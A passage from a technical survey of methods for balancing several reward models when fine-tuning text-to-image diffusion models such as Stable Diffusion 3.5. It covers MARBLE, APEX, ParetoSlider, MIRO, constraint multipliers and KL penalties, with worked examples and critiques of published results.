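1. 800 iterations on general prompts from Pick-a-Pic, with PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 as rewards
2. 300 iterations on GenEval prompts, with the GenEval reward added to those three
3. 200 more on the general prompts
4. 200 more on the GenEval prompts
5. 100 iterations on text prompts, with the text reward added to the same three

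The three general rewards are active throughout this schedule, and every stage adds its rewards with equal weights, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as training on one reward after another. It differs from a plain sum mainly in using the object and text rewards only on prompts made for them, which deals with much of the specialist-sample problem without any new mathematics. Zhao and colleagues fairly object that someone has to work out the schedule by hand and return to earlier rewards before the model loses what it learned from them.

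### MARBLE: a direction that helps every reward

*MARBLE* replaces the schedule with a calculation inside the training step. The full version goes like this:

1. Score every image in the batch on all five rewards, and compute a separate advantage for each reward from the mean and standard deviation of that reward for the same prompt.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each reward. This takes five backward passes, a backward pass being the calculation that works out how each weight in the network affects the loss.
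3. Scale every gradient to length 1.
4. Look for weights that are zero or more, add up to 1, and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible.
5. Multiply the result by the average length of the original gradients, to restore a normal step size, and add the KL penalty's gradient separately.

Using the shortest combination of the gradients ensures that the update doesn't work against any of the rewards. If the combination pointed away from one of the gradients, mixing in a little more of that gradient would make it shorter still. The rule comes from earlier work on training one network for several tasks. Its guarantee holds for small steps on the current batch, and if the gradients conflict completely, the shortest combination has length zero and the model doesn't move.

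Suppose a model has two weights and is trained on two rewards. The gradient of the first reward is (5, 0) and that of the second is (−0.6, 0.8), each pointing towards higher reward. Their sum is (4.4, 0.8). The dot product of this sum with the second gradient is 4.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = −2.0, which is negative, so a small step along the sum lowers the second reward. The first gradient outweighs the second because it is five times as long.

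Scaled to length 1, the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their shortest weighted average gives each a weight of one half and equals (0.2, 0.4). Its dot product with each scaled gradient is +0.2, so both rewards improve equally on this scale. Multiplying it by the average original length, (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, gives the final step, (0.6, 1.2).

With two rewards, the weights are always one half each, so the scaling accounts for the whole effect in this example. The weights begin to matter with three rewards. Suppose two rewards both have the gradient (1, 0) and the third has (−0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Equal weights of one third give about (0.47, 0.27), which harms the third reward slightly (−0.07). The shortest combination gives the third reward half the weight and splits the rest between the other two, which gives (0.2, 0.4) again. The real situation may well be similar, since PickScore,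 HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore are all general scores and could easily outweigh GenEval and the text reward.

On the five test batches, the full procedure raised the worst-off reward's average cosine from −0.13 to +0.37, and no reward was worse off in any batch. The average cosine over all rewards fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

### Cached weights and a single backward pass

Running five backward passes for the rewards and one for the KL penalty slowed training to 0.56 times the speed of training with a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate the weights once every ten steps and reuse them in between. The steps in between need only one backward pass for all the rewards, because of the form of the *DiffusionNFT* loss.

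The advantage affects that loss only through r, and the loss changes linearly with r. Averaging the separate gradients therefore gives the same result as averaging the advantages first and computing one gradient, provided the weights add up to 1 and the advantages stay below the cap of 5, which Zhao and colleagues say they always did. For example, if an image has an advantage of +2 on text, with weight 0.3, and −1 on preference, with weight 0.7, the values of r are 0.7 and 0.4, and their weighted average is 0.49. The weighted average of the advantages is −0.1, which also gives r = 0.49. This equivalence does not generally hold for GRPO's clipped objective, because the side on which it clips depends on the sign of the advantage.

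They also smooth the weights, because a single batch can be misleading. If none of the images gets a difficult layout right, the GenEval gradient carries little information, and without smoothing its weight may drop to almost zero and stay there for the next nine steps. Each new weight is therefore 70% the old weight and 30% the newly calculated one. If a reward's old weight is 0.2 and the newly calculated one is zero, its weight falls only to 0.14.

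With caching, training ran at 0.97 times the speed of the weighted sum and used 14% more memory. But the guarantee no longer holds on nine steps out of ten, because *MARBLE* then applies its weights to the original gradients instead of those of length 1. In the first example, weights of one half then give (2.2, 0.4), which points in the same direction as the plain sum and so also harms the second reward. On those steps, *MARBLE* is a weighted sum of separately normalised advantages, much like GDPO, except that the weights change during training.

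### In stages, all at once, or balanced

Zhao and colleagues compared *MARBLE* with two models trained by *DiffusionNFT* on the same five rewards. One is the staged model from Zheng and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues trained the other on a single sum of all five rewards from the start. All three models are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Score | Base, with guidance | In stages | All at once | MARBLE |
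|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.80 | 21.53 | 22.83 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.267 | 0.286 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.300 | 0.355 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.36 | 6.01 | 6.15 | 6.59 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | 3.49 | 3.04 | 3.52 |

Training on everything at once did worst of the three, and *MARBLE* beat it on all eight scores. *MARBLE* beat the staged model on five, though by only 0.04 on ImageReward and 0.03 on UnifiedReward. It matched the staged model on GenEval, but scored slightly lower on CLIPScore and clearly lower on PickScore.

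In Zhao and colleagues' table, the all-at-once model almost matches the staged model on the specialist objectives, scoring 0.92 on GenEval and 0.91 on text. It does worse than the staged model on the general scores, and its PickScore and CLIPScore are below those of the untuned model with guidance. These results contradict Zhao and colleagues' statement that the all-at-once model does "substantially worse on the specialist objectives", as their account of specialist samples predicts. A difference in reward scales would explain the results better. If the sum divides PickScore by 26, as Zheng and colleagues do, then the object and text rewards vary far more than PickScore does and largely decide the total.

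In another run, they doubled the weights of the GenEval and text rewards, the specialists that the sum had supposedly neglected. GenEval came out at 0.90 and text at 0.92, so neither really gained, while PickScore fell further, to 21.06, and HPSv2.1 to 0.285. They report no run with the weights changed in the opposite direction, which might have reversed much of the decline. The poor results from these two sums therefore don't show that every weighted sum must do badly.

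In a small test, 20 participants rated 30 images per method from 1 to 5 and preferred the balanced model. Image quality averaged 2.79 for the all-at-once model, 3.58 for the staged one and 4.41 for *MARBLE*, and match to the prompt averaged 3.60, 4.26 and 4.63. Zhao and colleagues claim no statistical significance for these results, and the test did not include the untuned model. Still, the large gaps in quality suggest that *MARBLE*'s lower PickScore did not make its pictures look worse.

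### Normalisation or adaptive weights

*MARBLE* normalises each reward separately and also adapts the weights. One of the paper's ablations (runs with a single component removed or replaced) helps separate the effects of these two changes. It keeps the separate advantages but fixes all five weights at 0.2. The *MARBLE* column below comes from the same set of runs, so it differs a little from the main results.

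| Score | All at once | Fixed equal weights | MARBLE | Weights solved at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.53 | 22.64 | 22.62 | 21.32 |
| CLIPScore | 0.267 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.267 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.355 | 0.301 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.15 | 6.55 | 6.59 | 5.89 |
| ImageReward | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
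| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.04 |

Normalising each reward separately, with fixed equal weights, accounts for most of the recovery in the general scores, including the whole gain in PickScore and 0.046 of the 0.055 gain in HPSv2.1. It also lowers the GenEval and text scores, perhaps because three of the five rewards, now equally weighted, are general scores. Adaptive weights make up that loss, adding 0.07 to each, and supply most of the gain in CLIPScore.

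It is less clear that the weights need to keep adapting. During training, GenEval's weight often rose to about 0.3, while HPSv2.1's mostly stayed below 0.2. Fixed weights near those values might work as well, but the paper doesn't report a run that uses them. Zhao and colleagues also got their best final results by switching to equal weights for a short last stage.

The fixed-weight run also casts doubt on the 80% figure. Averaging the five gradients is the same as averaging the five separately normalised advantages, so this run uses the same update that opposed a reward in four out of five batches. Yet it beat the all-at-once model on six of the eight scores. Evidently, a reward can rise over the whole of training even when the update opposes it on some batches.

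The last column fits the theory least well. The model follows the full procedure at every step, with unit-length gradients and fresh weights, so to first order no step works against any reward. Yet it scores about the same as the all-at-once sum. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise, because weights calculated from one batch vary widely, and their tests of the smoothing support this. When each new weight was only 10% old value and 90% new, GenEval fell to 0.86 and text to 0.80, both worse than the plain sum. If so, the gains come from keeping the weights steady rather than from the guarantee of helping every reward. Zhao and colleagues present the method as balancing rewards without manually tuned weights, but the developer has to tune a smoothing constant and a refresh interval instead. Refreshing the weights every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered PickScore from 22.83 to 21.97.

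### Which comparisons are fair

*DiffusionNFT* trains and tests its models without classifier-free guidance, and *MARBLE* builds on the same code. People normally run the base model with guidance, which raises its GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.63 with no extra training. The fair baseline is therefore 0.63, so reaching 0.94 is a gain of 0.31 rather than 0.70. That is still a large gain, and the tuned models also run the network only once per step, while guidance runs it twice.

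The choice of baseline matters more for the general scores. *MARBLE* raises PickScore by 2.32 points over the unguided model but by only 0.49 over the guided one. On CLIPScore, it scores 0.001 higher than the guided model, and slightly lower in the ablation run. The claim that all five rewards improve together is therefore well supported only against the unguided model.

*MARBLE* also reports that its method ranks first on "four held-out quality metrics", including HPSv2.1, but its set-up lists HPSv2 as a training reward. Only the other three metrics, Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, are truly held out, and on two of these the lead over the staged model is tiny.

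The paper ranks the models overall by a composite, which averages how many standard deviations each model lies above the table's mean on each of the eight scores. *MARBLE* gets 1.12 and the staged model 1.02. The standard deviations depend on which models the table includes, and the unguided base model scores so poorly that it inflates several of them. Removing it shrinks *MARBLE*'s lead from 0.10 to 0.05. If the all-at-once model is removed as well, the staged model leads by 0.09, so we can't tell from the composite which of the two is better.

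### How large systems combine their rewards

The developers of three larger systems from 2026 normalise each reward separately for at least part of training, then add the results with hand-chosen weights. None describes balancing gradients the way *MARBLE* does.

*DeepGen 1.0* is a 5-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, with an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Wang and colleagues tuned it on three rewards: win rates from pairwise comparisons, as in *Pref-GRPO*, a text-reading reward, and CLIP's image–text match. The weights depend on the prompt, which is a simple way to handle the specialist-sample problem. For prompts that ask for lettering, the text reward gets 0.7, preference 0.2 and CLIP 0.1. For all other prompts, preference gets 0.7 and CLIP 0.3, and the text reward is switched off.

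They also tested separate normalisation by training a version with joint normalisation for 1,000 steps. The two versions performed about equally at first and diverged after about 600 steps. On UniGenBench, the joint version scored 32.2 for text, against 35.1 for the full method, and 75.3 overall, against 75.7. On GenEval, the difference was 0.01. The text score had started at about 25, so most of the improvement came without separate normalisation. Together with *MARBLE*'s fixed-weight run, this suggests that separate normalisation has a real but moderate benefit, whose size depends on how mismatched the original reward scales were.

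Balancing the rewards does not protect abilities that none of them cover. Tuning *DeepGen 1.0* also lowered its scores for edits that require reasoning, from 13.3 to 10.8 on the RISE benchmark and from 77.5 to 75.7 on UniREditBench. None of the rewards covered this ability, and the tuning prompts were all for generating images from text.

Working on a larger scale, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team use three rewards for generating images in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*: match to the prompt, aesthetics, and portrait quality. They normalise each reward separately across the images generated for a prompt. They then weight the rewards by type of prompt, giving the portrait reward more weight for portraits and the match reward more weight for lettering. They call the separate normalisation "critical", but the main text of the report includes no run without it. They also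 discard prompts whose images all get similar combined rewards. This should make normalisation less likely to inflate meaningless differences, but a prompt can still pass the filter if one reward varies enough, even when the others barely vary.

When rewards belong to different tasks, Xu and colleagues tune a separate model for each task instead of adding the rewards together. One model generates images and another edits them, and a third, the student, is trained to imitate both. The student makes its own images, and at each denoising step it learns to match the velocity that the teacher for that task would give. The team judged the student better than a model tuned on both tasks at once, but they show only example pictures as evidence. The student scored 57.8 overall on the team's own benchmark, up from 55.2 for the untuned model, with gains in all five categories. Its Elo rating, which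 is based on people's votes between anonymous pairs of images, was 1193, up from 1115.

*JoyAI-Image* describes a case where simply adding rewards is wrong. An editing model has to follow the instruction and leave the rest of the picture alone. A model that returns the picture unchanged scores perfectly on consistency, and in a weighted sum that could make up for ignoring the instruction. *JoyAI-Image* therefore keeps the combined reward low whenever the instruction-following score is low, however consistent the picture is. It then computes separate advantages for its rewards and adds them with weights, using the *DiffusionNFT* loss. Tuning raised the overall score on GEdit, an editing benchmark, from 8.09 to 8.28 for English instructions and from 7.75 to 8.13 for Chinese ones. These figures cover the whole tuning stage, so they don't isolate the rule's contribution.

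*APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies GDPO to a related task, training a small language model to rewrite the user's prompt, with rewards computed from the resulting pictures. The rewards can still favour different wordings of a prompt, but they can't damage the image generator because training doesn't change it.

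## Choosing the balance, or setting a minimum for each criterion

A developer can choose the weights in a weighted sum of rewards, or the training code can compute them. Either way, the weights determine how large a gain in one criterion makes up for a given loss in another. Sometimes no gain is large enough. If a shop sign is missing a letter, a prettier street around it doesn't make up for the error. Correct spelling is then a constraint, meaning a minimum level that one criterion must reach regardless of gains in the others.

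Suppose a prompt asks for a sign reading COFFEE and the model makes three images, scored from 0 to 1 on text and on appeal.

| Image | Sign reads | Text | Appeal | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COFFEE | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | COFEE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | COFEE | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

With equal weights, image 1 ranks last even though it has the only correctly spelled sign. Raising the text weight to 0.7 puts it ahead of image 2 but not image 3, whose attractiveness still outweighs its spelling mistake. A minimum text score of 0.95 rules out both misspelled images, so image 1 wins however plain it looks. However, text improvements above the minimum don't affect the ranking, and if no image reaches the minimum, the rule gives no way to choose.

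A minimum can also select a compromise that no weighted average would. Suppose model R scores 90 for text and 60 for appeal, model S scores 60 for text and 90 for appeal, and model T scores 74 on both. No model beats another on both scores. With equal weights, R and S average 75 and T averages 74, and any other weights put either R or S further ahead. But T is the most appealing model that scores at least 70 for text, so choosing by appeal with that minimum would select it.

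### Measuring a set of compromises

Some methods produce a range of models or settings, each with a different balance between the rewards. Researchers compare these ranges using the hypervolume. They choose a reference point, usually a poor result, and draw a box from it to each model's scores. The hypervolume is the size of the region that the boxes cover together, which is an area when there are two rewards.

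Model Q from the earlier example scores 75 for text and 80 for appeal. With a reference point of 50 on both, its box has an area of 25 × 30 = 750. The boxes for R and S each have an area of 400. The three boxes overlap and together cover an area of 1,000. Model P scores 70 on both, so its box lies inside Q's and adds nothing to the total.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. If P is the base model and serves as the reference, R and S each fall below it on one score and so cover no area, while Q covers 5 × 10 = 50. A model that gains 20 points on text but loses 10 on appeal therefore scores zero.

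### Leaving the balance to the user

The cheapest way to offer a range of balances starts from specialist models. Rewarded soups, a technique from 2023, averages their weights:

θ = w_1 θ_1 + w_2 θ_2

Here θ_1 and θ_2 are the two specialists' parameters, and w_1 and w_2 are the desired shares, which add up to 1. The blend is an ordinary model that runs at the usual speed, and changing the balance requires no further training. But the developer has to train and store one specialist per reward, all with the same architecture.

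However, a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a blend of two networks may not behave like a mixture of the two. In an experiment by Ba and colleagues, the specialist tuned on the preference score HP beat the base model on HP for 90% of prompts. Blending it with a specialist tuned on ICT, in the ratio 2 to 3, cut that to 54%, removing most of the gain. Yet the blend beat the base model on HPS, another preference score, for 83% of prompts, while the two specialists did so for only 57% and 49%. In the team's human study, its own method won 74% of comparisons with an equal blend of four specialists and 76% with the untuned model, so the equal blend was probably hardly better than no tuning.

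Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the specialists' predictions instead of their weights. At every denoising step, each specialist proposes a bell curve for the next, slightly cleaner image, with centre μ_i and variance σ_i². The combined curve has

1/σ² = Σ w_i / σ_i²  and  μ = σ² Σ w_i μ_i / σ_i²

and the sampler draws the next image from it. If two specialists have the same variance, centres of 0.2 and 0.6, and equal shares, the combined centre is 0.4. If the variances are 1 and 4, the combined centre is 0.28, because the specialist with the narrower curve counts for more.

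Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older model, with short prompts about coloured objects. One specialist was tuned for ImageReward and the other for VILA, a score for aesthetic quality. The untuned model scored 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on VILA.

| Share given to ImageReward | Averaged weights: ImageReward | Averaged weights: VILA | Combined predictions: ImageReward | Combined predictions: VILA |
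|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Combining predictions did at least as well on both scores at every setting, but it took about twice as long (10.14 seconds per image instead of 5.08). Both specialists have to run at every step, and a third reward would add a third run.

They also prove that the combined curve is exactly optimal for the weighted reward. The proof applies to a modified training objective, which scores each denoising step by the expected reward if the base model finished the image from that point. It also assumes that every specialist is optimal under that objective. Real specialists are not, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

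### Training one model to accept a balance as input

*ParetoSlider* avoids the need for specialists by making the balance an input to the model, alongside the prompt. For each training prompt, the code draws a random set of weights, such as 0.3 for photorealism and 0.7 for sketch style. The model generates a group of images with those weights, and training rewards the images using the same weights. The code sometimes forces an extreme setting, such as 1 and 0, because random draws would almost never produce one. A small added network feeds the weights into the generator. After training, the user sets the balance with a slider and generates images at normal speed.

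The main test measured the trade-off between photorealism and sketch style, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 100 prompts. The hypervolumes were calculated from scores not used in training, rescaled to a 0–1 range across all methods.

| Method | Settings tested | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| One model with adjustable balance | 5 | 0.870 |
| Rewriting the prompt to ask for the style | 3 | 0.827 |
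| Flow-Multi, one model trained on selected images | 1 | 0.683 |
| Separate models with fixed weights | 5 | 0.435 |

The gap between this method and fixed weights is large, even though a model trained for a single balance should, given enough training, do at least as well at that balance as a model that has to cover all of them. Three of the five fixed-weight models were worse on both scores than some other model in the set, which suggests that nine rounds of training were not enough for them or that one reward dominated the other. Prompt rewriting is the more informative comparison. It came close with only three settings, which asked for a sketch, a photograph or an equal blend of the two. For image editing, turning up the ordinary text guidance came closer still, scoring 0.561 against 0.574.

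Style is an easy case for prompt rewriting because users can ask for it in words. An adjustable model might be more useful for spelling and counting, since users already ask for these in words and the model still gets them wrong. *ParetoSlider* does not test this.

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) report results on object counts and positions. They make the rewards an input when they first train the model, and use no reinforcement learning. They score each of 16 million training images on seven rewards, including measures of beauty, human preference and match to the caption. The network then learns to denoise each image given its caption and scores, so it learns from low-scoring images as well as high-scoring ones. To generate an image, the user sets the desired level of each score. A version of classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's output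 for high scores and its output for low ones.

By default, the user asks for the maximum on every criterion. Dufour and colleagues also tried lowering only the requested level of beauty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | GenEval | Counting | Position | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without rewards as input | 57 | 44 | 30 | 4.96 | 0.52 |
| All rewards at maximum | 68 | 61 | 46 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
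| Requested beauty lowered to 0.625 | 75 | 71 | 58 | 5.24 | 1.18 |

Asking the model for less beauty, at a setting of 0.625, raised its GenEval score by 7 points to 75 and lowered its Aesthetic Score by 1.04 points, most of what it had gained over the version without rewards. This is one of the clearest measurements of the trade-off between following a rule and looking good, since the network's weights are identical in both rows. The 0.625 setting gave the highest GenEval score in a sweep, so the 75 is probably slightly too high. PickScore and HPSv2 did not change at the precision reported, and ImageReward rose, so the loss may matter less to people than the Aesthetic Score suggests.

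Adding the inputs to an already trained model works slightly less well than training with them from scratch, so most people who tune an existing model won't get the full benefit. The method also doesn't check whether the picture reaches the requested score.

### Learning only from well-balanced images

Other methods settle on one compromise during training. Several train the model on images that no other image dominates. Parrot, an early example published by Seung Hyun Lee and colleagues in 2024, generates a batch of images, sorts them by dominance and applies reinforcement learning to the best ones, while a second network learns to expand the prompt. According to the paper *APEX* (2026), this wastes many of the generated images. CaPO, from 2025, uses the same idea to build a fixed set of training pairs. It adjusts the rewards to make them comparable, takes images from the frontier, and trains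 the generator to prefer one image in each pair to the other. It needs no new images during training but can't learn from anything outside the prepared set.

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to text rendering in images and also learns from the worst images. The model makes 16 images for each prompt, and three rewards score the rendered text, the match to the prompt (CLIP) and human preference (HPSv2.1). Training uses the images that no other image dominates and those that dominate no other image, and the rest get an advantage of zero. The example below has two rewards and four images.

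| Image | Text | Appeal | Dominates | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | C and D | good example |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | D | good example |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | D | ignored |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | none | bad example |

This scheme has a problem with lopsided images. An image with perfect text and the lowest appeal in the group belongs to both sets, because no image beats it on text and it can't beat any image on appeal. The filter also becomes less selective as the number of rewards grows. If three rewards were unrelated, an average of six or seven images out of 16 would be undominated.

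Fan and colleagues combine the selection with a curriculum that moves from easy prompts to hard ones. They judge a prompt's difficulty by the current model's average text reward on it, which the code measures again at each of three stages. They tuned AnyText, a generator that takes the shapes and positions of the letters as extra inputs. The results below are for English. Sentence accuracy is the share of texts that come out entirely correct.

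| Training | Sentence accuracy | CLIP | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.725 | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Selection only | 0.738 | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Selection and curriculum | 0.765 | 0.899 | 0.269 |

The full method improves sentence accuracy by 4 points over the weighted sum. About a third of that gain comes from the Pareto selection and the rest from the curriculum, which orders the prompts. The full method's HPSv2.1 score is slightly lower than the weighted sum's, but this probably doesn't matter, because people in a study with 22 participants preferred its images for text, match to the prompt and looks.

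### Changing the weights as training goes on

*APEX* keeps all the images and changes the weights instead. It normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then gives each reward a priority, which is the product of three factors:

- learning potential, the length of the reward's gradient as a share of the total for all the rewards
- a conflict factor, which is 1 if the reward's gradient opposes no other and falls towards 0 as it opposes them more
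- progress need, which is 1 plus the remaining distance to a target score, as a fraction of that target

A softmax turns the priorities into weights that add up to 1. In the test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned on four rewards at once, using only prompts for a sign with text. The hypervolume here is the product of a model's four gains over the base model, after scaling.

| Model | OCR accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | Hypervolume (× 10⁻⁵) |
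|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – |
| Tuned on text only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0 |
| Tuned on PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 |
| Four rewards, equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 |
| Four rewards, *APEX* | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 |

The main result is a hypervolume 10.9 times that of fixed weights. Most of this factor comes from Aesthetic Score, where the gain is 0.53 instead of 0.12. Hypervolume multiplies the four gains together, which turns moderate differences into a very large one and obscures a drop in OCR accuracy from 0.88 to 0.83. A developer who needs an OCR accuracy of at least 0.85 would have to choose the fixed weights.

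The factor is also sensitive to how it is calculated. Zheng and colleagues measured a PickScore of 22.34 for the base model with guidance. Using that instead of 21.72 would raise the factor from 10.9 to about 18, with no change to either tuned model. *APEX* also reports a second comparison of the same two runs, using ten checkpoints from each and a reference point from early in training, which gives a factor of 3.2.

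The changing weights may not contribute much. At the base model's scores, the progress factor is 1.36 for text and between 1.05 and 1.13 for the other three rewards. If the gradients were equally long and did not conflict, the weights would be 0.26 for text and 0.24 or 0.25 for the rest, almost the same as fixed equal weights. In the actual run, text had a consistently large gradient and therefore a high learning potential, which gives more weight to the reward that had dominated under the plain sum.

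Separate normalisation is a more likely source of the improvement. When the researchers removed it and kept the changing weights, the three scores for looks and preference stagnated. They did not test separate normalisation with fixed weights. Removing any one of the three factors lowered the hypervolume by 10% to 15%, but the hypervolume is a product of four gains, so the drop is roughly 3% or 4% per gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

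### A separate target for every prompt

All these methods try to push scores as high as possible for every prompt. Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a uniform high target and give each prompt its own target instead. When they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the range of scores differed clearly between prompts.

Their explanation of reward hacking has a gap. The usual loss is a constant target minus the weighted reward, and the constant has no effect on training because its gradient is zero. The actual problem is that the loss has no stopping point, and the method that Ba and colleagues propose adds one.

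Before training, the base model makes 50 images for every prompt, and the undominated ones become that prompt's targets. During training, the code pairs new images with targets by optimal transport, which here finds the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between scores. Suppose two new images score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) on text and appeal, and the targets are (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). Matching each image to the nearer target gives a total of 0.04, and the opposite pairing gives 1.04. Training therefore pushes the image with good text toward slightly better text and appeal, not toward a different kind of picture. It uses the rewards' gradients, so object counts can't serve as a reward.

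Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also checks sample images for damage and removes the reward that seems responsible. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving only ICT and HP, and training resumed from an earlier checkpoint each time. From about step 800, the targets came from the model's own better images instead of the prepared ones. The preparation took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

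The finished model beat the base model on both ICT and HP for 48% of prompts, compared with 36% for the HP specialist and 30% for the best weighted sum of four rewards. The prompt-specific targets probably don't explain this gain, because a version that Ba and colleagues trained with such targets but without optimal transport also reached only 30%. The finished model also had to satisfy only two rewards, while the weighted sums had to satisfy four, and there was no weighted sum of ICT and HP alone for comparison. On CLIP, one of the discarded rewards, the finished model beat the base model for only 44% of prompts. Dropping a reward resolves the conflict by giving up one of the criteria, though that may well be sensible if the reward is unreliable.

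### Enforcing a minimum with a multiplier

None of these methods lets a developer require an OCR accuracy of 0.90 and then make the pictures as attractive as possible. The standard mathematical tool for that is the Lagrangian method. Let r_0 be the reward to maximise, r_k the rewards with a minimum, and c_k the minimums. E stands for the average over prompts and images. The problem is to

maximise E[r_0] subject to E[r_k] ≥ c_k for every k

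The method gives each minimum a multiplier λ_k, which is never negative, and trains the model to maximise

E[r_0] + Σ λ_k (E[r_k] − c_k)

After each training step, or every few steps, the code updates the multipliers with a step size η:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η (c_k − E[r_k]))

Suppose the minimum for text is 0.90, the step size is 2 and the multiplier starts at 0.50. If the average text reward is 0.80, the multiplier rises to 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70. If the average then improves to 0.86, it is still below the minimum, so the multiplier rises again to 0.78. When the average reaches 0.94, the multiplier falls to 0.70, and appeal regains some influence.

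At each step, the model still trains on a weighted sum of rewards, with λ_k as the weight. The developer no longer has to guess λ_k, because the code raises it until the text reward reaches its minimum. This also limits reward hacking somewhat, because λ_k shrinks once the reward is above the minimum, which reduces the incentive to exploit it further. However, the model can still exploit a flawed reward to reach the minimum.

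If the model can't reach the minimum set for a criterion, the multiplier grows without limit until the other criteria no longer affect training. The multiplier also reacts late, so the scores can swing back and forth around the minimum. The code must compare raw scores with the minimum, because normalised advantages always average zero within a group, whether the model spells 50% or 95% of the letters correctly.

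Shervin Khalafi and colleagues brought this approach to diffusion models in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (2025). Training keeps the model as close as possible to the base model while requiring each reward to meet its required minimum, so closeness takes the place of r_0. Among the methods that adjust weights, *APEX* is the most similar to using a multiplier, because its progress factor also grows when a score falls short of a target. But that factor always stays below 2, while a multiplier keeps rising until the model meets the requirement.

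### What an average leaves open

A minimum on an average guarantees nothing about any single image. An average text reward of 0.90 could mean that every sign has about one wrong letter in ten, or that nine signs in ten are perfect and the tenth is unreadable. Similarly, if half of a model's images score like model R's and half like model S's, the model averages 75 on both text and appeal. It would meet a minimum of 75 on each without making a balanced image.

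Replacing the graded reward with a pass or fail for each image helps with the first problem, because the average is then the share of images that pass. *JoyAI-Image* works on single images more directly, by keeping the total reward low for any edit that ignores the instruction. Neither method is a guarantee, because the reward only affects what the model learns, and the model can still make a bad image later. A developer who needs certainty about a particular sign has to check the finished picture and discard it if it fails.

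Averages can hide weak groups of prompts as well. If 80% of the prompts ask for a single word and the model scores 1.0 on those, it can score 0.5 on the longer texts and still average 0.90. Giving each type of prompt its own minimum and multiplier prevents this, but the minimums have to differ because a score that is easy to reach for one word may be impossible for a paragraph. If a minimum is impossible to meet, its multiplier would keep rising, giving everything else less and less weight in training.

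## Limiting how far tuning moves the model

Rewards and minimum scores protect only the qualities they measure, and no set of scores covers everything that makes a picture look right. Developers therefore also limit how far tuning can move the model from its starting point. The base model learned from a huge collection of images what hands, fur and shop fronts look like, and the tuned model keeps most of that knowledge if it stays close to the base model. Staying close also helps keep the rewards accurate. *HPSv3++* (2026) points out that a reward model learns from a fixed set of images, and that its scores become unreliable as the tuned model's images become less like the images in that set.

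The usual limit is the KL penalty, with strength β. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, start from a standard result about the ideal model under this penalty. It makes each image x with a probability proportional to

p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where p_base(x) is the base model's probability of making that image and r(x) is the reward. Suppose image A is a natural-looking shop with one malformed letter and a reward of 0.9. Image B has a perfect sign in a garish, distorted street and a reward of 1.0. The base model makes A 100 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, the extra reward multiplies B's relative chances by exp(1), or 2.7, so the tuned model still makes A 37 times as often. With β at 0.02 the factor is 148, and B becomes the more common image. As β approaches zero, the ideal model stops making A at all. (The β values in GRPO code aren't comparable with these, because GRPO uses normalised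 advantages.)

The formula also explains the penalty's drawback. Suppose B is instead a correct picture of ten giraffes, which the base model almost never makes. The penalty suppresses it just as strongly, because the formula depends on how rare an image is, not why.

### The penalty for one denoising move

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log(p_tuned / p_base) over the images that the tuned model makes. Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for whole images, so *Flow-GRPO* works with one denoising move at a time. The sampler sets the width of each move's bell curve, so the tuned and base models have curves of the same width with different centres. The divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their centres, divided by twice the variance. The centres depend on the velocities,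 which gives

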